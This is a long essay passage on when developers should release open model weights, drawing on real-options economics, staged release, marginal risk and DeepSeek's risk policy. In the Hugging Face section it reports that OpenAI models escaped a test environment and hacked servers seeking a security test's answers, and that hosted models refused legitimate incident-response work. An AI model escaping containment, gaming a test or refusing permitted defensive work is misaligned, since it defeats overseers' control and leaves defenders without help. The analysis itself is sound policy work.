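Economists have also worked out how large the benefit of an irreversible investment must be to justify investing now rather than waiting. The standard treatment is Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, which compares a chance to invest with a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that invests gives up the option to wait, and it should count the value of that option as part of the cost.

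In the simplest version, the cost is fixed while the benefit moves up and down at random. The firm can wait as long as it likes. It should invest once the benefit reaches this level:

required benefit = cost × b ÷ (b − 1)

When the benefit rises by 1%, the value of the option rises by b%. At the right moment to invest, the net gain (benefit minus cost) must equal the value of the option and rise by the same percentage when the benefit rises. A 1% rise in the benefit raises the net gain by benefit ÷ (benefit − cost) per cent. Setting this equal to b and rearranging gives the rule. If b is 2, the benefit must be twice the cost.

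The interest rate r, the volatility σ and the yearly cost of delay δ determine b. Volatility is the typical size of a year's random change in the benefit, as a percentage. The cost of delay is the return the firm gives up each year by waiting, as a share of the benefit.

b = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √[((r − δ)/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ²]

If the interest rate and the cost of delay are both 4% and volatility is 20%, b is exactly 2. If the cost of delay rises to 24%, b rises to about 11.2, and the benefit needs to exceed the cost by only about 10%. The table gives the required benefit as a multiple of the cost, with the interest rate held at 4%.

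| Yearly cost of delay | Volatility of 20% | Volatility of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.00 | 3.73 |
| 8% | 1.39 | 2.28 |
| 12% | 1.23 | 1.82 |
| 24% | 1.10 | 1.38 |

*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982), which models both benefit and cost as varying at random, found that under "surprisingly reasonable" assumptions it may be best to wait until the benefit is twice the cost. But this threshold falls quickly when delay causes large losses, so the doubling rule alone is not a general reason for caution.

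To apply the rule to weights, a developer could take the benefit to be what the public gains from having the weights, beyond what hosted access already provides. The cost would be the expected harm from misuse that the developer couldn't reverse. Volatility would be how much the developer expects its estimate of the balance between them to change in a year. In the lower-risk case, the average benefit is 90 points and the average harm is 60, a ratio of 1.5. At 20% volatility, the developer should wait if the loss from delay is 4% a year and release if it is 8%.

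The comparison is strained, though. A firm building a factory usually knows roughly what it will cost and is mainly unsure about future sales, while a developer of open weights is most unsure about the harm a release might cause.

The two kinds of uncertainty also change differently over time. The price of a product can keep fluctuating for decades, but a developer's uncertainty about its model should shrink as evidence accumulates, so further waiting teaches it less. Bernanke pictures an investor's belief as an urn of white and black marbles, and each observation adds a marble. A new marble changes the proportion of white ones a good deal when the urn holds three marbles and very little when it holds three hundred.

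News about a model also often arrives in a single jump, such as a test result or a serious incident, instead of through small daily changes. The previous section assumed that the benefits and harms of release both fade by 10% a month. If the investment rule is adjusted for that fading, with 20% volatility and a 4% interest rate, the benefit has to exceed the expected harm by only about 13%, so the lower-risk developer should publish immediately. The single-stage calculation gave the opposite answer, a gain of 20 points from waiting one month. The two conflict because a developer can learn far more from a month of good testing than from a month of ordinary fluctuation. A developer that can describe its next test should therefore use the single-stage calculation. The investment rule is more useful as a reminder that a benefit slightly above the expected harm may not be enough to justify releasing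 now.

### Patches and pivots

*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) applies the theory of investment options to AI companies and tries to explain why they alternate between quiet periods, series of small updates and occasional major changes. In the model, a firm privately observes the state of its technology and reputation. It can make a "patch", which is cheap and easy to reverse, or a "pivot", such as a move to a new base model, which costs more and is harder to reverse. The firm also decides how often to publish noisy results about performance and safety, and customers adopt the product once their opinion of it is high enough.

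If controlling the flow of results is cheap, the firm does best to announce a short silence when it nears a major decision and then make its change in one step. Buhai predicts that companies will publish fewer results just before a major release and many more when it happens. He also predicts that debt may distort the timing of pivots but should have little effect on patches if they are easy to reverse.

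The model bears only indirectly on whether to publish weights. Its firm maximises its own value, and the public learns mainly from the firm. In a staged release, the developer is supposed to learn from outsiders whether the AI model is safe for everyone. The firm can also change its product again after a pivot, whereas a developer cannot recall published weights. The paper still suggests that a company that controls when evidence appears may time its disclosures to protect its reputation. Outsiders therefore shouldn't assume that it will use every waiting period to inform them.

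### Learning that requires release

The theory of waiting has a weak point in its assumption about how people learn. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explains that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", meaning that information about the consequences of development would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. If people can learn only by acting, they may learn nothing by waiting. Bernanke himself named learning by doing as a possible reason to invest early in some uncertain situations.

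Christophe Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* examines the extreme case in which only an irreversible commitment produces new information. The usual reason for caution can then disappear. Charlier's example is the release of genetically modified organisms. Critics of staged release can argue similarly that hosted access to a model doesn't show what thousands of strangers will do when they have the weights and can retrain the model, combine it with other software and run it unobserved. Some benefits are equally hard to foresee, because the people who discover them may not be ones the developer would have thought to invite to an earlier stage.

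Supporters of staging have a good reply when a developer can get the information through a smaller commitment, such as releasing a weaker version or giving partners access. The University of Texas at Austin, one of OpenAI's partners, trained GPT-2 further on specialised material to see whether software could still detect its output. A partner can do this kind of work without the developer releasing the weights publicly.

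A developer can also learn only so much from full release in time to use it. In the invented example, publishing the weights and then discovering the truth is worth 30 points, the same as publishing and discovering nothing, because the developer can't act on the discovery. Publication may reveal least about the groups most able to do harm. Solaiman and colleagues could monitor amateurs on public forums, but they acknowledged that well-resourced groups, such as those backed by states, are much harder to observe.

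The objection is stronger when more models are on the way. Suppose a second model will have the same stakes as the lower-risk one, and will be dangerous exactly when the first is. Learning from the first release whether the models are dangerous would then be worth up to 60 points when the developer decides about the second. This supports learning by use, especially if the developer would learn little from stages. But it makes the first release an experiment that could harm people, and the argument works only if the developer finds out what happened and the next model resembles the last. Where a stage could provide most of the same information, the developer should try the stage first.

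### Benefits that never come back

The harms of delay are irreversible too. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that because time runs in one direction, any loss is in a sense irreversible. A patient whom a model could have helped this spring gains nothing from its release in the autumn. On this view, supporters of waiting call the harms of release irreversible but treat the harms of delay as though they could be undone.

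Advocates of waiting can answer that irreversibility matters in the theory because it limits later choices. A developer that withholds weights for a month can usually still publish them afterward, but it can't withhold them once they are published. The benefits lost during that month are real, but the previous section already counted them in the cost of delay, so counting them again as a separate irreversible harm would exaggerate the case for release.

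This answer is sound as long as the opportunity survives the wait, but sometimes it doesn't. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that reversibility is a matter of degree, and that delay often reduces the total benefit gradually and sometimes misses an important opportunity entirely. A research team may have funding to adapt a model only this year. A hospital may sign a long contract for a closed product because no suitable open one exists yet. A rival's release can also end the opportunity.

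The OECD describes the same difficulty in climate policy. Some people would postpone emissions controls because the science is improving and the money spent may be impossible to recover, but warming continues in the meantime and some of its damage may be permanent. Since either choice can close off options, the irreversibility effect no longer gives a general presumption in favour of waiting. The decision depends on how much each choice closes off and how soon the evidence will arrive.

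Suppose the lower-risk example includes such a window, which might close during the stage and leave release worth nothing. A one-month stage would otherwise be worth 50 points, against 30 for immediate release, so the developer should wait unless the chance of missing the window is above about 40%. For a three-month stage, the limit is about 26%. The higher-risk developer has no such limit because its default is to withhold.

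## The case for releasing sooner

The case for quick release succeeds if most models carry little risk and most stages are too slow or too uninformative to justify the wait. It doesn't require open models to be harmless. Much of the argument is therefore about how much danger a release adds and how much people lose by waiting.

### Who has to prove what

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, objected to a habit forming among American developers of publishing weights only for models behind the frontier. OpenAI and Meta both seemed to accept this limit. OpenAI had just published gpt-oss, its first open language model in about five years, and had approved it partly because it was weaker than the company's closed models. Meta had delayed its largest open model and was citing new safety concerns as a reason to withhold its most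 capable ones.

The commentary proposes the opposite default. Governments should permit powerful open models unless they pose an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce, and anyone proposing a restriction should provide evidence that meets a minimum standard of confidence. A speculative estimate of a terrible outcome would not be enough. The commentary points out that a developer's safeguards are only one defence among several, since banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can fix software flaws and laboratory suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. It also argues that caution has risks, because a permanent gap between open and closed models would leave everyone dependent on a few companies for an important technology.

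This is a stronger argument about law than about a single developer's decision. A developer that can learn nothing more should make the same choice whether its 10% estimate is a guess or the result of years of research. Confidence matters when a test could change the estimate, and an uncertain estimate is easier to change. So low confidence is a reason to run a stage if the stage can supply the missing evidence. If it can't, the developer may wait indefinitely for proof that no test can give, which the commentary warns against.

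How much proof to demand also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a government allowed restrictions only when a model was more likely than not to be dangerous, a developer could publish at a 49% risk and, with the invented stakes, lose 243 points on average. The commentary doesn't propose that standard or any other numerical one. It compares AI with groceries and electricity, which nobody would restrict without compelling evidence. But a government can restrict an electricity supplier later if it turns out to be dangerous, whereas the commentary concedes that a developer may be unable to withdraw an open model.

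Some of its evidence is also out of date. In August 2025 the commentary judged that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig said it had documented the first fully autonomous ransomware attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. The same month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers. That attack came from models inside OpenAI, so it isn't direct evidence about the danger of open weights, but the advantages AI can give an attacker are no longer negligible.

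The commentary and the advocates of staging disagree less than they first appear to. If necessary, the commentary would accept a rule requiring developers of leading models to obtain an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with government institutes and record their reasons for publishing. Under the definitions used so far, that is a short stage. The two sides disagree about what to do when the evaluation finds nothing conclusive. The commentary would allow publication, while a developer following the earlier calculation would first ask how likely the evaluation was to detect a real danger.

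### Risk compared with what already exists

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out the standard version of the marginal-risk argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They compared the risk from open models with the risk from closed models and older technologies such as web search. They examined seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly measured how much risk open models added. Researchers had disagreed partly because they studied different parts of the problem under different assumptions.

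Kapoor and his colleagues found low marginal risk in some cases, such as the automated search for software flaws, where experience with earlier tools was available. For most kinds of misuse, they found too little research to tell. They also expected the answer to change as models and defences improved, so a finding from 2024 can't show that a model released in 2026 is safe. The work therefore doesn't prove that open models are safe, though people sometimes cite it as proof.

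How long a developer should wait can depend heavily on marginal risk, the harm that release adds. The 600 points of harm in the invented example should include only this added harm. If attackers could do two thirds of that damage with other tools, the loss falls to 200 points and the decision threshold rises from 14.3% to about 33%. Immediate release in the lower-risk case is then worth 70 points instead of 30. The stage with 50% power and 5% false warnings adds only 5.5 points before any loss from delay, and the developer should wait at most about three weeks for it, down from 5.8 months. The higher-risk developer, which would withhold by default if the loss were 600 points, should now release by default, so it also loses value by waiting.

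But if attackers have good substitutes, hospitals and researchers may have them too. If substitutes reduce the benefit of release by two thirds along with the harm, every number in the calculation shrinks in proportion and the limit returns to 5.8 months. Anyone who claims that the added risk is small and the lost benefits are large has to explain why the substitutes are more useful to attackers than to everyone else.

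Withholding weights may delay defenders more than attackers, because attackers can steal weights or buy access through intermediaries, while a hospital or a small security team often can't. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds on Kapoor's framework by estimating the delay separately for each group. Whether a substitute is adequate also depends on the task. Commey points out that a model may be an adequate substitute for finding software flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion, so similar scores on a general test don't prove that a release adds nothing. Casual attackers, who lack the contacts and skill to obtain a substitute, may gain almost the full benefit of a new model.

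### What people lose while they wait

Even when a developer hosts the model during a stage, people lose whatever they can do only with the weights.

The clearest example is work with confidential data. A hospital or bank that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send its records to the developer. A hosting company can promise to keep those records private, but the hospital or bank has to trust that promise. Until the weights are released, the hospital or bank can use an older open model, accept the hosting company's terms or postpone the work.

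Weights also let people adapt a model to a language, a profession or private documents. According to AI Frontiers, by August 2025 developers had shared over 38,000 adaptations of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. These counts show how much people experiment, but not how many adaptations people use. *Beyond the Binary* reports that in July 2025 half of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were general-purpose models less than a year old. If people use a model mainly in its first year or two, a three-month delay removes a substantial part of its useful life.

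Researchers need weights to study a model's inner workings and for some kinds of security testing. They also need a copy that stays available so that others can repeat their experiments, and closed developers regularly retire old models. A hosting company's filters can also block legitimate work. Kapoor and his colleagues mention a team that used models without safety filters because it was simulating human behaviour, including toxic speech. A delay postpones most of this research rather than preventing it, and a developer can reduce the loss by giving selected researchers early access. Some questions also require more than weights. To find out how a model acquired a bias, researchers usually need its training data, which few developers publish.

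Finally, open weights create competition, because any company with suitable hardware can host the model. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3 on one marketplace, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. In the summer of 2025, a million tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word) cost an average of $0.23 for open models and $1.86 for closed ones. A wider choice of models may also protect against shared failures, since a flaw in one model affects every service that depends on it.

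Low prices help attackers as well. Commey reports estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute of the cost of having a model carry out a long practice attack on a test network. At advertised prices, a run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. Competition from free models might also reduce the revenue that pays for new research, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted during the American debate over open models in 2024.

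### Putting a price on the delay

Nagle and Yue produced the best-known estimate of how much money open models could save. They collected daily prices and usage from May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets customers switch easily between models and handles roughly 1% of the market. Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue, although open models averaged about 90% of the closed models' score on a test of graduate-level science.

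For each closed model, Nagle and Yue looked every week for an open one that was both cheaper and better on a standard test. When they found one, they calculated what customers would have saved by switching. The typical saving was about 70% of total spending. In a market estimated at $35.1 billion for 2025, that comes to $24.8 billion a year. Under other assumptions, the total ranges from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

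Delaying a release by three months would not cost $6.2 billion, a quarter of the $24.8 billion estimate, because customers could already have switched to the cheaper models and had not. Some had good reasons, such as the expense of rebuilding software around a different model. Eastwood explains in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that the estimate leaves out this expense. Others may not have known about the alternatives. Releasing one more model sooner would not remove either obstacle.

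A second calculation in the same paper comes closer to the cost of a delay. Nagle and Yue estimated that existing users of open models would together pay between $350 million and $1.23 billion more a year if they had to move to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. If every open model disappeared for three months, those users would therefore pay roughly $88 million to $308 million more. Delaying a single model would cost them much less, because most could use another open model in the meantime.

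These smaller figures don't count people who run models on their own machines, or the value of adaptations and new research, which Nagle and Yue think could exceed the savings they measured. The market has also changed since 2025. *Competition is a discovery procedure*, a blog post by the investor Tunguz, puts open models at 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that he could classify as open or closed. If customers elsewhere have moved in the same direction, the savings from open models are probably larger now. But Nagle also works for the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, so an estimate from someone with no such connection would be useful.

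The loss would be greater if delay became normal practice. One developer's pause has a small effect on users partly because other developers keep publishing. Nagle and Yue found that open models took an average of 27 weeks to match the leading closed model on the science test in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks a year later. If every developer of leading open models waited an extra three months, the gap would return to about 26 weeks.

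Investors' reactions are less helpful. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) compares US government bond yields in the 15 trading days before and after model releases. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one. Investors may therefore see the two kinds of release differently. But a change in yields could reflect expectations of growth, fears of disruption or unrelated news, so developers can't use it to estimate what would be lost by delaying a release for a month.

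No one appears to have measured the benefits lost by delaying a particular model. *Beyond the Binary* also found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open models. This lack of evidence is a problem for the burden-of-proof argument, because if opponents of release need confident evidence of harm, supporters should have comparable evidence that the lost benefits are large. The 10% monthly loss in the invented example is a guess, and a developer should calculate its own figure based on who needs its weights and the best alternative model available to them.

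### The Hugging Face investigation

An average loss can hide a large loss to someone who needs a model urgently, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. OpenAI's models had escaped from a restricted test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers, apparently looking for the answers to the security test they were taking. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from July 9 to July 13, according to its technical report, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

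To find out what the attacker had done, the security team needed AI models to read the records. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first used leading commercial models through their hosting companies. The records contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the companies' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and reports that they refused much of the work.

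The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on the company's own machines. It helped them reconstruct the sequence of events, identify the stolen credentials and decipher most of the attacker's encrypted code. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran locally, the team could analyze the stolen credentials and attack records without sending them outside the company.

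Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, less than a month before the attack. If it had held back the weights for two months, Hugging Face could not have used the model in its investigation. An older open model might have done the job nearly as well, but Commey notes that nobody has published a comparison. The incident therefore shows that a delay of weeks can deprive a defender of a tool it would have used, but not how much worse the investigation would have gone without it.

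It also shows that hosted access is not always an adequate substitute for weights, even for a well-known company doing legitimate work. Supporters of open models drew broader conclusions. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models do easily. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for CEPA, a policy institute, claimed that the open model had defused the danger and that restrictions may leave defenders worse off than attackers. But Hugging Face says that GLM-5.2 only analysed the attack, and that the company itself ended it by closing the vulnerability, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing stolen credentials.

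One incident can't show how often safeguards block legitimate defenders or stop attackers. A refusal during an emergency is more likely to make news than the many investigations in which a hosted model helped. Publishing more weights also wouldn't have prevented this attack, which came from an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission", but his business depends on open models. The company was more cautious in its own disclosure, saying that the case is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models and advising defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines.

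Defenders could follow that advice without every model becoming public. Commey suggests that important organisations keep an approved model on their own machines, or that hosting companies create an emergency service for verified investigators. Either might have been enough for Hugging Face. But someone has to make these arrangements before an attack, and a small hospital is less likely to be included than a famous technology company. Public weights are available to defenders whom nobody thought to select, but also to attackers.

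### Who gains and who bears the risk

One objection to quick release is that it benefits the people who use a model while exposing everyone else to harm. A company that cuts its software bill by 80% gains from an open model, but the victim of a cyberattack may never have used one. Howard's proposed ceiling on imposed risk is one response.

Release can also benefit people who don't use the models themselves. Hugging Face's customers gained from a faster investigation even if they had never run an open model, and a hospital's patients may gain from a tool they never see. Withholding weights can benefit the company that keeps them, because it can charge for access, collect data on how people use the model and make it harder for customers to leave. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher quoted by CSET, accused lobbyists of exaggerating the dangers of AI on behalf of large companies, some of which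 would prefer not to compete with open models.

Some evidence suggests that publishing weights costs a company money in the short term. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used data from Hugging Face to estimate a model of how developers choose their degree of openness. They estimated that the immediate benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs, so developers who publish must be doing so mainly for longer-term reasons. A developer under pressure for revenue may therefore find safety a convenient reason to withhold its weights.

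This reply weakens the assumption that a cautious developer is acting for the public, but it doesn't answer the objection. Misuse harms its victims just as much even if some other company would have profited from withholding the model. Developers can also profit from releasing too early. An open model can attract customers to a company's other products or undercut a rival's, while the harm from misuse falls on strangers.

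Suppose the developer in the invented example counts all of the benefits of release but only a fifth of the harm. Its decision threshold rises from 14.3% to about 45%, and it will publish models that are far too dangerous for everyone else. If it also counts only a fifth of the benefits, the threshold returns to 14.3%. If publishing would cost it more in lost sales than it expects to gain, it will withhold even a model it knows is safe. A developer's preference is therefore poor evidence for or against release, and outsiders need to see its estimates of harm and benefit separately from its profits.

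## The case for withholding until safety is shown

The AI Frontiers commentary would let a developer publish a model's weights unless someone shows that the model is dangerous. Others would have developers of the most capable models withhold the weights until they can show that publishing them is safe. Their concern is limited to models that might help someone kill a great many people, and they doubt that any stage a developer could practically run would justify releasing one.

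### The comparison with weapons material

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare advanced AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which also have both civilian uses and the potential for mass destruction. They worry about terrorist groups and small pariah states, which could use a capable model to design a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure.

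Governments try to keep such weapons from spreading by controlling their ingredients. Hendrycks and colleagues propose similar controls for AI. Governments would track advanced chips and protect the weights of the most advanced systems from theft. AI companies would detect and block malicious use, much as firms that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model would undo much of this, because anyone could download them.

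The comparison is imperfect because inspectors can count and weigh uranium, whereas anyone who has model weights can copy them. Control is therefore harder to keep and matters most before the first copy gets out. The comparison also shows how bad misuse could be but not how likely it is, so a developer still has to find out whether its own model would give a terrorist real help.

### The power a stage would need

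Suppose that in the higher-risk case, where the chance of danger is 20%, a dangerous release would lose 10,000 points instead of 600. Immediate release would then be worth 80 − 2,000 = −1,920 points on average, and the decision threshold would fall from 14.3% to about 1%.

The stage with 50% power and 5% false warnings was worth 16 points when the loss was 600. Now it is worth nothing. A clean result still lowers the probability of danger to 11.6%, but publishing at that probability would lose about 1,074 points on average. Even if a stage never gave a false warning, release after a clean result would be worthwhile only if

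80 > 2,000 × (1 − power)

The power must therefore be above 96%. The table shows how the requirement grows with the loss.

| Loss if the model is dangerous | Decision threshold | Power needed at 20% risk, with no false warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 14.3% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 96% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 99.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 99.96% |

A lower initial risk helps only a little. At a 10% risk, immediate release would be worth −910 points, so that developer should also withhold by default and would need a stage with a power above 91% to justify release.

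Adding stages may not be enough. If one dangerous model in twenty is dangerous in a way that no tester thinks to look for, all the stages together have at most a 95% chance of catching a dangerous model.

The larger loss also doesn't make information more valuable. If a developer would otherwise withhold the weights, it gains from a stage only when the model turns out to be safe, so perfect information is worth 80 points, the same as when the loss was 600. If getting that information took a year, and the effects of release faded by 10% a month, it would be worth about 23 points. The burden of running a nearly perfect stage could easily exceed that, in which case the developer should withhold the weights without running the stage.

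### Why an uneventful stage is not enough

*Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes tiers of openness that depend on a model's assessed risk. Developers would publish weights only if they had credible evidence that they could effectively mitigate the risks. It warns against treating the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety, because people may discover that a model was too dangerous only after its release.

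This goes slightly too far, since a clean result is some evidence of safety if the stage could have revealed the danger. But that evidence may be much too weak to justify release. With a loss of 10,000 points, a clean result justifies release only if a safe model is more than 25 times as likely to produce it as a dangerous one. With a loss of 600 points, 1.5 times is enough. A few weeks without a reported incident will seldom meet the higher standard, because monitoring rarely detects danger that reliably.

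People who favour withholding therefore ask for a test that a dangerous model would almost certainly fail. For example, a developer might have specialists retrain the model for weapons work and find that it still gives them no useful help. The test has to cover altered versions because other people will change the model after release. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it, and standard evaluations often missed the change.

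"Credible evidence" is a vague standard. *Beyond the Binary* found no commonly adopted rule for when advanced models are safe to publish, so one company can freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous. A developer that adopts this view has to decide for itself how strong the evidence must be, and the table shows how much the required strength depends on the loss the developer assumes.

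### What hosted access preserves

Supporters of this view argue that hosted access keeps most of the benefit, because people can still use the model for writing, programming and research. If hosting supplies half of the benefit, publishing a safe model adds only 50 points, and the power needed to justify publication rises from 96% to 98%. If hosting supplies 80%, the power needed is 99.2%.

Hosting is less useful to people who need the weights themselves, such as Hugging Face's investigators, but the case for withholding doesn't depend on the benefits of hosting. The 96% figure rests on the assumption that the public gets no benefit until the weights are released.

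Hosting has its own risk when the assumed loss is this large. If hosting supplies half of the benefit, hosting the higher-risk model is worth 40 points on average. A 2% chance that someone would steal the weights and do the full damage if the model was dangerous would cancel those 40 points. Anyone who withholds weights because of a possible catastrophe should therefore also insist on very good security at the company that keeps them.

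### DeepSeek's policy

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek, one of the best-known developers of open-weight models, published a summary of how it manages severe risks. The company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights but set conditions under which it would not release them. It did not announce that it was withholding any particular model (Exame, 2026).

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The company rates a model separately in each area by comparing it with existing models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model with less general ability than its rivals can therefore still receive the strictest rating for cyberattacks.

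| Level | How the model compares in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, approval by the ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Red-line analysis must show a documented safety margin |

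The red lines mark risks that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. L3 comes closest to withholding until safety is shown, because the weights stay private unless analysis shows that the remaining risk is far enough from the red line. At L2, the middle level, DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards that still work after release, according to Cheng (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. Staged release can therefore be considered at L2, but it can't replace the safety margin at L3.

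DeepSeek assesses the weights separately from its website and API, so it may approve a model for hosted access but withhold the weights. Before publishing weights, it tests the model without the hosted service's filters, because those don't come with the download. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reports that the company also distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that tends to do so. The absence of that tendency is less reassuring when the weights are open, because anyone who downloads the model can train it to behave differently.

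The safety margin is the hardest part to judge from outside. In the example with a loss of 10,000, a developer might create a margin by halving the probability of danger it will accept, from about 1% to 0.5%. A stage would then need a power of about 98%. The Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* quotes a statement by DeepSeek that its red lines "rest mainly on expert judgement". Relying on judgement is understandable for events that have never happened, but two groups of experts could reasonably draw the lines in different places.

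The company's own staff also make most of the decisions. The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and teams including safety, legal and product, and may invite outside experts. However, DeepSeek promises to publish a summary of its test results, including any external ones, and its reasons for each release. It had also commissioned an independent assessment of one of its models from Concordia AI, which published the results in November.

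It isn't clear whether the policy still stands. Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by December 4, and describes its contents from copies that social media users had saved.

### A standard that moves with rivals

Because DeepSeek's levels depend on other models, a model's level can fall without any new evidence about the model itself. If a rival publishes weights that are stronger in every risk area, an L3 model becomes L1, and DeepSeek may release it after an ordinary evaluation.

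This makes sense if the developer cares only about marginal risk, since attackers could by then download something better. But it means that one careless release by a rival loosens the restriction for every developer that follows the rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned about this kind of gradual increase in total risk. DeepSeek partly addresses this by recording each model's cumulative as well as marginal contribution to risk, and by setting red lines that don't have to move when rivals advance. Those lines offer the least protection at L1, where the policy does not call for the additional analysis.

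A purely relative rule would not satisfy someone who agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues. That person would want to know whether a model could help a terrorist build a weapon, and its rank among other models doesn't show that.

### Losses too large for any evidence

A critic can object that the case for withholding depends entirely on the assumed loss. Every stage has a power below 100%, so a clean result from any stage will be insufficient if the assumed loss is large enough. Someone could therefore reject any evidence of safety by assuming a worse catastrophe.

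Large assumed benefits can distort the calculation just as easily. If publishing a safe model were also worth 10,000 points, perhaps because it might help researchers stop a pandemic, the decision threshold would rise to 50%. Supporters of withholding can reply that researchers could get most of that benefit through hosted access, while a terrorist would have to get past the host's safeguards. The strength of this reply depends on what the research requires and how well the safeguards work.

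The example also exaggerates the danger by assigning the same enormous loss to every dangerous model. Most harmful releases would probably cause fraud, intrusions or other serious but limited damage. Suppose only one dangerous model in fifty would cause a loss of 10,000 points and the others would each cause a loss of 600. The average loss would then be 788 points, and the power needed at a 20% risk would fall from 96% to about 49%, if the stage detected both kinds of danger equally well. A developer should therefore estimate the probabilities of catastrophe and ordinary harm separately.

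Concern about catastrophe can still be reasonable. If specialists have watched a model give real help with a weapon, a large loss is no longer speculative. But people who want to withhold a model should be able to describe how the catastrophe would happen and what test result would persuade them that it wouldn't.

### When other developers publish anyway

One developer's restraint may not stop a dangerous capability from spreading. If DeepSeek withheld its strongest weights, companies could still use open models from Alibaba, Moonshot AI and others, as Inc. Russia points out. Chinese developers have continued to publish weights despite concerns about misuse, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, and President Xi Jinping has encouraged openness while calling for AI to remain controllable. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety test results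 for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that a rival will soon publish a model with the same benefits and dangers. If the rival publishes, the developer's own release would change nothing, but in the other 10% of cases, releasing the higher-risk model would lose 1,920 points on average. Withholding is therefore worth 192 points overall, so the developer should withhold even though doing so will probably make no difference.

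The answer changes if the rival's release would cause the harm but provide none of the benefit. The developer's release would then still provide 80 points of benefit, so the developer should publish if it is more than 96% sure that the harm will happen anyway. It should be suspicious of such confidence, because its rivals may be reasoning the same way about its own release. If each developer publishes because it expects the others to, together they can cause a harm that each would have preferred to avoid. *Beyond the Binary* and *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore address governments as well as individual developers.

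### Reconsidering a withheld model

A developer that withholds weights can still release them later. Defences may improve, a better test may become available, or other models may make the withheld one less important. If better defences reduced the loss from 10,000 points to 600, the stage with 50% power and 5% false warnings would be useful again. But if its value faded by 10% a month, after a year the stage would be worth only about 4.5 points instead of 16, a loss to the public.

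The developer can also change the model. DeepSeek's policy allows it to substitute another version or restrict particular capabilities if the risk is too high, and Alibaba and Tencent have released models that are less able to carry out cyberattacks. This preserves more of the benefit than withholding the model entirely, although defenders may lose some useful abilities. It works only if the dangerous ability is hard to restore, and the developer has to test that by trying to restore it.

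A company that earns money from hosted access may have little reason to reconsider withholding its model's weights. It can reassure outsiders by setting a date for the next review and saying what evidence would lead it to publish them. If no realistic evidence would be enough, it should say that the decision is permanent, so that hospitals and researchers who need the weights can make other plans.

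## The case for delay as time to prepare

A developer may have good reason to wait even if it expects to learn nothing more about its model. During the delay, other people can repair software, tighten security and screen orders for dangerous materials, so that a harmful release would do less damage. This adaptation differs from learning, which helps the developer choose between releasing and withholding the model.

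### What preparation adds to the calculation

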